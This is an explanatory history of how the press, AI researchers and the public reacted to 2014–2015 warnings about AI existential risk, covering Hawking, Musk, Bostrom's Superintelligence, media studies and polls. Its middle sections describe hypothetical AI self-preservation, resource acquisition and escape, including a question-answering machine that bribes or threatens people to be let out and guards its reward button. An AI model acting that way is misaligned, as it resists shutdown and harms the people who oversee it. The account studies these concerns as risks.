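# Press and expert reaction to warnings about artificial intelligence, 2014–2015

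## Who was warning about AI by 2014, and what they claimed

In 2014 and 2015 the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity reached a mass audience. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made the claim in interviews, in talks and on Twitter. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued for it in his book *Superintelligence*, named for a machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Newspapers repeated the warnings, often beside pictures of the killer robots from the *Terminator* films, and several leading AI researchers mocked the warnings. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave "AI alarmists" its Luddite Award, a mock prize named after the English machine-breakers of the 1810s.

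The people with the most at stake worked in AI safety, the research that aims to keep AI systems, including ones much more capable than today's, doing what people intend. The few researchers in the field in 2014 had to decide how much to say in public. A researcher who expects an article to put a picture of the Terminator above her quotation and a colleague's joke below it has a reason to avoid journalists. It is harder than it seems to tell whether the episode taught researchers to do so, partly because people confuse the journalists who exaggerated the warnings, the experts and lobbyists who ridiculed them, and the critics who attacked the journalists.

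### The argument

Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, explained the warning about AI for general readers in December 2014, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. His argument, which has little to do with angry robots, begins with a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Nobody had built one, and the argument does not depend on when one might be built. Unlike the software of 2014, such a machine would make its own plans and carry them out in pursuit of a goal, which might be as ordinary as making paperclips or winning an election.

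Muehlhauser borrows two points from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook. The first is that a machine's goal may not match human values, because people find it very hard to state those values. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will tend to preserve itself and gather resources, whatever its goal, because both help it achieve that goal.

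Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, which he had used since 2003, shows how the two points combine. Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It makes none if someone switches it off, so the plans that yield the most paperclips are those in which nobody can. More metal and electricity also yield more paperclips, and the goal is never complete. The goal contains nothing about people, so nothing in it counts against using up the land, energy and materials they need. Muehlhauser quotes his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky on the result: "you are made of atoms it can use for something else."

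Muehlhauser thought that a machine of this kind probably would not "wake up" or be malicious, and that people who imagine either are reading human psychology into it. His argument requires neither consciousness nor hatred, so the picture of a robot that turns on its makers gets the mechanism wrong. That picture can also falsely reassure readers who doubt that machines will ever feel anger, because they may think this doubt answers the argument.

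Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed, had put the reasoning into academic form in 2012 and 2013 as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the theses imply that intelligence does not guarantee moral behaviour and that dangerous behaviour is a common outcome unless designers prevent it.

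The two theses cannot settle how likely any of this is, as Muehlhauser conceded. He wrote that the safety problems might look easier after a few more decades of research, or that governments might cooperate as they did under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. He wanted work to begin early because he expected it to take decades. He did not think human-level AI was close, and both he and Bostrom expected it later than AI scientists typically did.

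He also reported a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who expected human-level machines this century. On average, they gave a 40% probability that the effects would be "on balance good", the highest for any outcome, and an 8% probability of "existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Muehlhauser warned against relying on the survey, because people who build AI systems are not experts in long-range forecasting and their record at predicting progress in their own field was mixed at best.

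### A small circle

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up AI development. He then came to think that future systems could become superintelligent and dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger, which scientists in the field largely ignored. A San Francisco newspaper described its first annual conference, in 2006, as a "coming-out party" for transhumanism, the movement that hopes to transform human bodies and minds through technology. The institute was still marginal in 2011, when its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

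The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, traces FHI's start in 2005 to a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, a small part of which paid for a few researchers for three years. At first they worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. The shift to AI was unplanned. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks in general, and Sandberg recalls that the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired two technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

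Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and an FHI administrator became its first executive director. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came last. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, announced a panel for 24 May 2014, chaired by the actor Alan Alda, on synthetic biology, personal genetics, economic disruption, autonomous weapons and long-term AI. Tallinn spoke on long-term AI. He was also one of FLI's five founding members, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014).

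The four organisations' judgements were far from independent. Yudkowsky had spoken at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and Tallinn helped to found two of the four. Most of the leading figures were philosophers, physicists or entrepreneurs, which left them open to the objection that a warning deserves little weight when the person giving it is not an AI researcher (the "credentials objection"). This objection never applied to the whole group. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk at FHI's 2011 conference, and Russell gave the keynote at another Oxford conference in 2013.

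Russell also signed the article that opened the public phase of the warnings, which he wrote with Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek for *The Independent* on 1 May 2014. Brigitte Nerlich (2023) highlights it in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press. Prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, the four argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, possibly the worst in history.

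### Terminators before Musk

Science fiction had been hindering discussion of advanced AI for years. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up the subject, the first reply was a film title more than half the time. Journalists would ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if those were the only possibilities.

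His objection was partly about probability. A story commits to one detailed course of events, and each detail makes it less likely to come true. He measured this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. Singling out one scenario from 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the list to four. Someone who begins by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped the first 98 bits and is arguing over the last two. He also thought films misled people by showing a long war between two sides, which makes them ask who will win, when a superintelligence might leave no time for a war.

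When CSER became news in November 2012, the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a photograph of the Terminator, with a caption about machines that turn on humans. It explained that the films' computer system, Skynet, "gained self-awareness and fought back". Further down, Price contradicted the picture by describing the danger as "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". Oddly, the BBC listed biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change among the dangers that CSER would study, but not AI. The report ended by saying that the centre would open the next year, "Survival of the human race permitting".

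Other outlets also amplified the warnings, meaning they reported them more strongly, or with more lurid imagery, than the people who issued them had. In New Zealand, Satherley's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (2012) opened with the plot of *The Terminator* and then asked if it could become a reality. A day later, The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) put "(believe it or not)" before the centre's purpose and "Terminator style" after it. Both articles appeared before Musk had made headlines on the subject.

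Nerlich's search of a newspaper database gives a better picture of how the press usually covered AI risk than a handful of articles from one week. She looked for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found about 200 in British papers up to June 2023. The first, from October 2007, mostly expresses excitement about technology, in connection with a television series on which Bostrom was a guest. The next ones she discusses are from 2012, when some tabloids began calling CSER the centre for Terminator studies. Her search would miss stories about robot takeovers that didn't use the phrase "existential risk", so it probably undercounts the cruder ones.

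*Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, collects six headlines about CSER and offers an explanation for the press's use of the Terminator. According to the post, newspapers like the contrast between old Cambridge and wild future threats. Editors also need a picture that everyone recognises, and for automation gone wrong that picture is the Terminator, however clearly the researchers explain that they mean something else. Papers then copy one another, and later journalists form their idea of the subject from the copies. The Uehiro Centre shared offices with FHI for years, so its view is a sympathetic one, and the six headlines were picked for the post and are not a representative sample.

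The post argues that people judge from the surface of a message whether it is worth any thought, partly because taking a "silly" idea seriously would make them look foolish too. It considers several ways researchers could avoid this and finds a drawback in each. They could give the topic a name too bland for newspapers to cover, such as "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then the public and the funders would not care either. They could speak only to important people, but those people are at least as afraid of looking foolish as everyone else. They could play down the radical parts, but they would soon spend their time hushing colleagues who mention them. The post instead recommends leading people slowly from one sensible claim to the next, and acknowledges that this does not fit a sound bite and may take a lifetime.

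People close to FHI were worrying about ridicule, and considering staying quiet because of it, before the famous warnings. Anyone who blames the coverage of 2014 and 2015 for making researchers shy therefore has to show that the worry grew. Sandberg remembers that many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision", and that the institute often worried about too much media exposure, which took up time and could set off chains of misunderstanding. But he also says that FHI never had a problem with outreach, and that some of its members loved it. He was looking back over nineteen years and gives no date for the worry, so we can't tell from his memoir when it was strongest.

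### Why AI researchers disliked big claims

AI researchers had their own reasons to be uneasy, because their field had twice gone through an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapsed after inflated promises. In Britain, most public funding disappeared after a 1973 government-commissioned report by the mathematician James Lighthill found that AI had not delivered what its advocates promised. The second winter began in the late 1980s, when companies lost faith in expert systems (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists) and the market for the special computers that ran them crashed. Recovery was slow. Ough describes a winter still only easing in the early 2010s, later than most accounts would put it.

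Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, changed the mood. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Technology companies began hiring researchers who could do this work, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind. When Hawking and Musk began to speak, researchers who had spent years defending an unfashionable method had therefore enjoyed about two years of success. Predictions that AI would destroy the world, like promises that it would soon do everything, gave the public the impression that machines were much further along than they were, and older researchers remembered how funding had fallen after the last round of disappointment.

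The fear was reasonable, but MIRI and FHI had mostly not made the claims people feared, since their argument did not depend on AI arriving soon. This was not clear from the headlines. AI practitioners also doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and this complaint had more substance. Sandberg says that FHI's people responded by attending AI conferences and publishing there, which partly conceded the point. It is hard to tell from the outside how much of the hostility came from memories of the AI winters and how much from disbelief.

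### Main events, April 2014 to January 2016

Two open letters of 2015 are easy to confuse. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published one about research priorities in January, after a conference in Puerto Rico. FLI's *Our history* dates the conference to 2–5 January. The other letter, in July, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Nerlich puts the weapons letter at the start of the year, though the newspaper report she quotes is from August.

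| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | The film *Transcendence* opens in cinemas |
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their warning in *The Independent* |
| 24 May 2014 | FLI holds its launch event at MIT |
| July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain |
| August 2014 | Musk tweets that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons |
| October 2014 | Musk, speaking at MIT, calls AI the biggest existential threat |
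| December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI's conference in Puerto Rico brings AI researchers and safety researchers together |
| January 2015 | FLI publishes its open letter on research priorities |
| July 2015 | FLI announces its first AI safety grants |
| July 2015 | AI researchers, Hawking and Musk sign the open letter on autonomous weapons |
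| October 2015 | Bostrom briefs a United Nations committee |
| November 2015 | *The New Yorker* profiles Bostrom under the title "The Doomsday Invention" |
| December 2015 | Musk and others announce OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, with $1 billion in pledges |
| January 2016 | ITIF gives its 2015 Luddite Award to "AI alarmists" |

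## Hawking and Musk in the newspapers, and how typical the coverage was

Most of the famous coverage came from four statements, two by Musk and two that Hawking made or signed. Journalists amplified these warnings, endorsed them by telling readers to take them seriously, or mocked them. Many did two of these in one article, with a lurid headline or picture above a sober text.

### The *Independent* article, May 2014

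*Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which Hawking signed with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, is calm for most of its length. It begins with weapons that choose their own targets, which armed forces were already considering, then moves to the economy, where AI might bring both great wealth and great upheaval, and only then discusses machines cleverer than people. Hawking and his co-authors argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain does. They added that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design, an idea they credited to a 1965 proposal by Irving Good. Such a machine, they wrote, might end war, disease and poverty. Creating it would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

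The four complained that people were neglecting the issue. They wrote that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly tell them to call when they got here, yet people were treating AI in much the same way. They named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI among the few places doing serious research. Tegmark had an interest in saying so, since he had helped to found FLI.

The *Independent* ran the piece under Hawking's name, with a headline that referred to the film and ended "are we taking AI seriously enough?" Russell, the only AI researcher among the four who wrote it, appeared in the biographical notes at the bottom. In the United States, TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* opened with the claim that creating autonomous robots and successful AI could be the last thing humans ever do, though the *Independent* piece did not use the word "robot".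 TheBlaze also put a picture from Honda of one of its robots beside a photograph of Hawking.

TheBlaze amplified the warning, but mostly in the headline, the opening and the picture. Further down, it quoted the condition about avoiding the risks and the passage about ending war, disease and poverty, so anyone who read the whole piece got a fair account. It did cut a quotation just before the names of the four institutes, so readers learned that hardly anyone was studying the problem but not who was. In October, the Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* described the original article simply as the essay that started arguments about whether robots would enslave us.

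### Musk's tweets, August 2014

On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this was increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.) He qualified the comparison with nuclear weapons only with the word "potentially", and gave no argument for it beyond recommending the book.

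*Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) has an inaccurate headline, since Musk had not mentioned robots, but the article explained the argument better than most newspapers did. It quoted at length from Bostrom and two of his colleagues at FHI, Daniel Dewey and Stuart Armstrong. In one of Dewey's examples, the designers of a machine that only answers questions reward it by pressing a button, so its goal becomes to collect as many presses as it can, forever. It might bribe or threaten someone into letting it out, and then turn much of the Earth into machinery that protects the button. People would be near the top of its list of threats because they might stop the button from being pressed.

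By that point Pasick had presented the real argument. He then closed with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures simulated copies of everyone who failed to help create it, and Yudkowsky's furious reply to the person who posted it. The argument doesn't depend on the basilisk, which is the part most likely to make an outsider think the people quoted above it are odd. Dewey's words, from a patient interview with another magazine, appeared between robots and the basilisk.

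Other outlets split along similar lines. IBTimes' *Elon Musk* quoted the tweet accurately in its headline but told readers that Bostrom's book "involves a robot uprising", which it doesn't. Cheredar (2014), in *Elon Musk calls Artificial Intelligence 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'*, endorsed the warning because of Musk's career, saying that when such a man speaks "it's best just to listen". The article's picture was a stock image credited as "Robot cyborg war machine". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* granted that the comment would be easy to dismiss as science fiction, but gave it a hearing because of Musk's prominence. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, opened her ABC News report by saying that Musk feared AI most, not nuclear war, although he had called AI only "potentially" more dangerous than nukes.

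Musk himself had already made the link with the *Terminator* films that appeared in press coverage. In June he told the business channel CNBC that he had put money into AI companies mainly to keep an eye on the technology, and that nobody in *The Terminator* had expected "some sort of Terminator-like outcome" either. Even articles that rejected the comparison sometimes used images from science fiction films. TechCentral's *Our machines could one day threaten us* (2014), published eleven days after the tweets, begins by stating that the risks "in no way resemble" the Terminator, but the picture above that sentence shows HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

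The coverage brought the small organisations some publicity. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), posted on 5 August, records that Tech Times and Business Insider had named CSER and FHI among the few centres working on the subject.

### "Summoning the demon", October 2014

Musk spoke about AI again on Friday 24 October, at a centenary symposium of MIT's aeronautics department. He had been talking about rockets and Mars when, more than an hour in, someone in the audience asked about AI. He guessed that the biggest existential threat was "probably that". Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* (2014) quotes the policy conclusion he drew: he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, so that nobody does "something very foolish". Then he said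 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and described the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control it.

The most lurid phrase in the episode, about summoning a demon, was Musk's own. It wrongly suggested malice, the misreading that Muehlhauser would try to correct in December. Musk's story, in which a man with holy water is sure he can control the demon, was about overconfidence. That is closer to what Bostrom argued, but headlines were too short to include it.

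Most outlets put the demon in the headline and a photograph of Musk beside it, and made him sound more certain than he was. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote for *TIME* that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms", although the remark began as a guess. Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014) reported his inclination towards some oversight as a strong suggestion that there must be strict regulations. The *Independent*'s report, which the Oxford Martin School reproduced as *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, left out regulation altogether. It also endorsed the warning, saying it had "particular weight" because of Musk's record as a technology pioneer. Fox News gave the most careful of these accounts. It kept Musk's "probably" and his call for international oversight, and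 observed that he named no particular threat and seemed to be theorising out loud.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* ran the subtitle "Why Elon Musk thinks so" and said that when such a pioneer worries about AI, the world listens. It also quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who thought worry about AI was irrelevant compared with mass surveillance and unwinnable wars, and expected people to ruin the planet before AI worked.

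Open mockery came mainly from technology sites. HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* raised the possibility that Musk was just trying to rile people up. The Daily Dot suggested that he was getting into the Halloween spirit, and a commenter on Slashdot compared the fear of powerful computers to Mickey Mouse losing control of the mops and brooms. Some ordinary news reports were milder and mocked him only in their choice of words. Scripps News referred to Musk's "AI phobia", and Entis, writing for *Entrepreneur*, to his "paranoia of a Terminator-like future". Neither report argued that he was wrong, but both described his fear as a symptom, so readers had no need to ask whether it was justified.

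### Hawking's BBC interview, December 2014

On 2 December the BBC broadcast an interview in which Hawking discussed an upgrade to the computer system he used to speak. Asked about the simple AI in it, he said that primitive forms of AI had already proved very useful, then added, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He thought such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", couldn't compete.

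The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* kept the important qualifiers "full" and "could" from Hawking's warning, and also quoted someone more optimistic. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a decently long time, though he allowed that a machine cleverer than us might help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us. The BBC put the subheading "Rise of the robots" over a passage that opens with Carpenter's view that the computing power and algorithms for full AI were still a long way off.

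References to the Terminator films entered the coverage as the story spread. The South China Morning Post's *Stephen Hawking warns Terminator-style artificial intelligence could wipe out humankind* is a clear example of amplification. It makes the comparison in both the headline and the text, but the Hawking quotations it prints don't mention the Terminator. The picture, a still from *Terminator Salvation*, shows Christian Bale, who plays the leader of the human resistance, rather than a killer robot. *Stephen Hawking*, in London's free business paper City AM, opened with a "robot revolution" that could end humanity as we know it.

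In South Africa, TimesLIVE's *Should we be spooked by the ghosts in the machine?* (2014) said it was "wise" to listen to the speaker, then asked if the screenwriters of *The Matrix*, *2001* and *The Terminator* had a point. Four days after the interview, the news agency AFP distributed a longer report on the debate, Ingham and Mollard's *Artificial intelligence* (2014), which began with HAL, the rebellious machines of *I, Robot* and the Terminator before turning to Hawking. Universities used similar images. When Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, replied to Hawking, the college's news page showed Hawking next to a robot.

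The brevity of the warnings explains much of this. Hawking said that machines would improve faster than we do, but he said nothing about their goals and gave no reason why a faster mind would harm us. Musk had given none in his tweet either. The paperclip argument supplies that reason, but it takes several sentences to explain. A journalist with a one-line warning and no explanation of how the harm would happen will tend to borrow the explanation every reader knows, which in this case came from a film.

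Pictures of the Terminator were rarer in these reports than later complaints suggest. The South China Morning Post used a still from the series. TheBlaze and VentureBeat, where Cheredar's piece first appeared, used pictures of other robots, and the reports on Musk mostly showed Musk. Mentions of the films in the text were much more common. But these reports are not a random sample, and they include no British tabloids, where the imagery was probably worst.

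### How newspapers usually wrote about AI

Reports on a famous warning can't show what newspapers normally printed about AI. The best evidence for that comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They gathered everything the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million articles, and extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

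Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph. On scales of one to five, they rated how closely it concerned AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked the hopes (such as better healthcare) and concerns (such as lost jobs, military uses and loss of control) it raised from a list. Fast and Horvitz dropped the paragraphs that had little to do with AI and averaged the ratings for each article. They counted an article as optimistic if its average optimism rating was above three and pessimistic if it was below three.

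Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009, and both kinds of article became more common. So the newspaper's readers in 2014 and 2015 were seeing many more pessimistic and optimistic articles about AI than before.

The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control, however, more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. AI articles as a whole also became far more common, so the number mentioning loss of control must have grown much more. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics rose too, as did hopes for healthcare and education. The keywords most closely tied to AI in 2010–2015 included "doomsday", along with driverless vehicles, start-ups and e-learning.

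The rise began before Hawking and Musk gave their warnings. Fast and Horvitz quote, as one example, a front-page *New York Times* article from 2009, five years before those warnings, about computer scientists who were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. They suggest the article as one possible cause of the surge in coverage. Horvitz had co-chaired the debate, a panel of the main American AI society that met at Asilomar in California.

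The study's result on loss of control is less reliable than its result on optimism. Across thirty years there were only 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than 3 in every 100 paragraphs. To avoid missing any, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of three workers had ticked it. When they tested this rule on a different concern, military uses, it caught every true case, but about one label in five was wrong. Their definition of loss of control also gave Skynet from the *Terminator* films and the 2015 film *Ex Machina* as examples, so a film review could have counted as a fear. Workers agreed 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic, which is decent for a judgement of that kind but far from certain.

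Fast and Horvitz checked the trend against a second source. They trained a program on the workers' labels to recognise talk of losing control, ran it over every post on the discussion site Reddit that mentioned "artificial intelligence" from 2010 to 2015, and found the same rise. This suggests that the trend wasn't peculiar to one newspaper's editors. It can't show that the press caused the worry, because Reddit's users were reacting to the same events as the newspaper's reporters and were also reading their coverage.

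### Was the press biased against AI?

Many people in AI assumed the press was hostile to the field, and Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested this assumption in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*. They call the belief that negative coverage, particularly *Terminator* imagery, is to blame for public worry about AI the "Terminator Syndrome". They used a Google tool to score how positive or negative news from 1956 to 2018 was, and found no support for the claim that coverage of AI was negative.

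Garvey and Maskal say the belief that the press is negative about AI matters because it can keep scientists away from journalists, whether or not it is true. This is also relevant to how the episode affected safety researchers. If Garvey and Maskal are right, some of the reluctance to speak in public came from an exaggerated idea of how negative the press was.

Their measurement is weaker than their argument. Fast and Horvitz had already noted that ordinary sentiment analysis doesn't capture optimism or pessimism about the future, which is why they paid people to read the articles. A sentence can forecast disaster in neutral words. A tool that scores words also ignores pictures, so the still from *Terminator Salvation* would not have affected the score of the article below it. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, add that such tools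 are black boxes whose scores are hard to interpret.

Other studies using different methods mostly agree with the finding. A review by Ryazanov and colleagues found that most studies reported positive framing overall, with a slight drift towards the negative over time. A University of Delaware thesis, *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), helps to explain why researchers remember Frankenstein even so. It was a small study of three large newspapers and a cable news network. Most of the stories were positive, but science running out of control was one of the two most common ways of framing AI, along with social progress. Earlier work summarised in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) found that newspapers mentioned benefits more often than risks, but were more specific about the risks. One article about extinction is more memorable than ten pleasant ones about voice assistants, particularly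 to AI researchers.

Nerlich searched English-language news worldwide for articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 published since 2005, with the main increase starting only around 2017. British papers mentioned Musk more often from 2015 onwards, alongside Rees and Bostrom. The coverage in 2014 and 2015 gave a few people a lot of attention, but there was much less of it than in later years.

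No study here measures how the tabloids covered Hawking and Musk. In six of the most comprehensive studies that Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed, the *New York Times* was the main source, and the great majority of studies looked only at American or British outlets. Their own study includes the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Sun*, among the eighteen most visited free news sites in English, but it covers the year around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Daily Express' *Are Killer Robots a threat?* (2018) carried the headline "TERMINATOR killers 20 years away", but one headline from 2018 is weak evidence of how often similar ones ran in 2014.

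Later findings can't fill the gap either. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines about AI and argue that alarmist wording feeds public fear, and *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news now leans towards caution more than news elsewhere. Both describe a press that has had years of deepfakes, layoffs and chatbots to write about, so they are poor evidence about 2014–2015, when the typical AI story was about a driverless car.

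### What the public thought

Four months after Hawking's interview, between 30 March and 2 April 2015, Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried. A majority of 55% were not too worried (28%) or not at all worried (27%), but 72% expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy.

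The warnings had not reached many respondents. Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35% had heard nothing. Worry hardly varied with exposure. One of the two worried answers was chosen by 44% of those who had heard a lot, 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If the headlines had frightened the public, one would expect those who had heard the most to be the most worried.

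This test is imperfect. The group that had heard a lot was only about 120 people, so its figure could be off by about nine points either way. College graduates had also heard more about AI and were much less worried (28%, compared with 54% of those with a high school education or less). News coverage might have made educated readers more worried than they were before, but because they started out less worried, the two effects would cancel out. Still, the poll doesn't support the idea that the press had caused a panic.

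Monmouth repeated a 1987 Cambridge Reports question about whether computers with artificial intelligence would do society more good or more harm. Monmouth University (2023) asked it again after the release of ChatGPT.

| Expected effect of AI on society | Cambridge Reports, 1987 | Monmouth, 2015 | Monmouth, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
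| About equal good and harm | 29% | 43% | 46% |

The share of people expecting harm barely changed in 36 years, but the share expecting mostly good had fallen by nearly half by 2015. Nobody can tell whether Hawking and Musk contributed to that decline, because there were no measurements between 1987 and 2015.

In British polls, many more people called AI a threat when asked about it directly than when asked to choose among possible causes of human extinction. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reports a YouGov survey for the British Science Association in which 36% saw the rise of AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. That same year, according to YouGov (2023), the firm asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and only 5% chose robots or AI.

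Films had probably done more than newspapers to prepare readers for these warnings. *The Terminator* was thirty years old when Musk tweeted. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), an eight-country study of attitudes to AI, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Leaving out a picture of a robot would not have stopped readers from thinking of one.

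### The effect on policy

Officials may have listened more closely than the public did. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) compiled a chronology of public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 and traced their effect on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos called the people who issued these warnings "expanding experts" because the press extended their real authority in physics or business to AI, where their knowledge was doubtful. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and recommended bringing them into policymaking.

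The headlines support part of this. Cheredar, TimesLIVE and the *Independent* all told readers to heed a warning because of who had given it, and said little about the reasoning. However, newspapers reported the first of the four statements as Hawking's, although one of its four authors was an AI expert who had co-written the field's leading textbook. Headline writers therefore caused some of the absence that Galanos describes by naming only the author their readers knew.

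With a chronology, it is also hard to separate the effect of the speakers from that of the technology. AI was improving quickly between 2014 and 2018, and governments would have written about it anyway. A warning's appearance in a policy document shows that officials had noticed it, but not whether it changed their decisions.

In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos turned to the experts. Researchers in the older, symbolic tradition of AI, which programs explicit rules, remembered the AI winters and often criticised talk of existential risk. Specialists in neural networks had once avoided the label "AI", partly for fear of raising expectations they couldn't meet.

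## How reviewers received Superintelligence

Many people first heard of *Superintelligence* through Musk's tweet, which gave none of its reasoning, but reviewers had the whole book to judge. Bostrom supposes that people will eventually build a machine with human-level general intelligence, which could then take over improving AI and soon far exceed human ability. He applies the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses to this machine and concludes that people have to work out how to control it before anyone builds it.

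The book sold far better than academic philosophy usually does. It appeared on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books in August 2014, and Musk's tweet that month presumably helped. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College in London, calls it "best-selling".

### The reviews

Specialist journals were the most respectful. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work on the subject, and called it a "must-read" for anyone interested in humanity's long-term future. *Machine Smart*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, traced the fear of intelligent machines from the golems of the Talmud through Isaac Asimov's science fiction, but didn't use that history to dismiss Bostrom. It praised his erudition and summed up his conclusion as advice to be "damn careful" about the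 machines we build.

Newspaper reviewers were respectful but doubtful. The *Financial Times* reviewer complained of opaque, professorial prose but thought Bostrom had shown that society should start thinking about the risk now. *The Economist* said the book contained a lot of speculation but was still valuable, because the arrival of a second intelligent species would matter so much that even a remote prospect deserved hard thought. *The Guardian*'s reviewer pointed out that existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense and that predictions of human-level AI had been failing since the 1960s, but advised against ruling it out.

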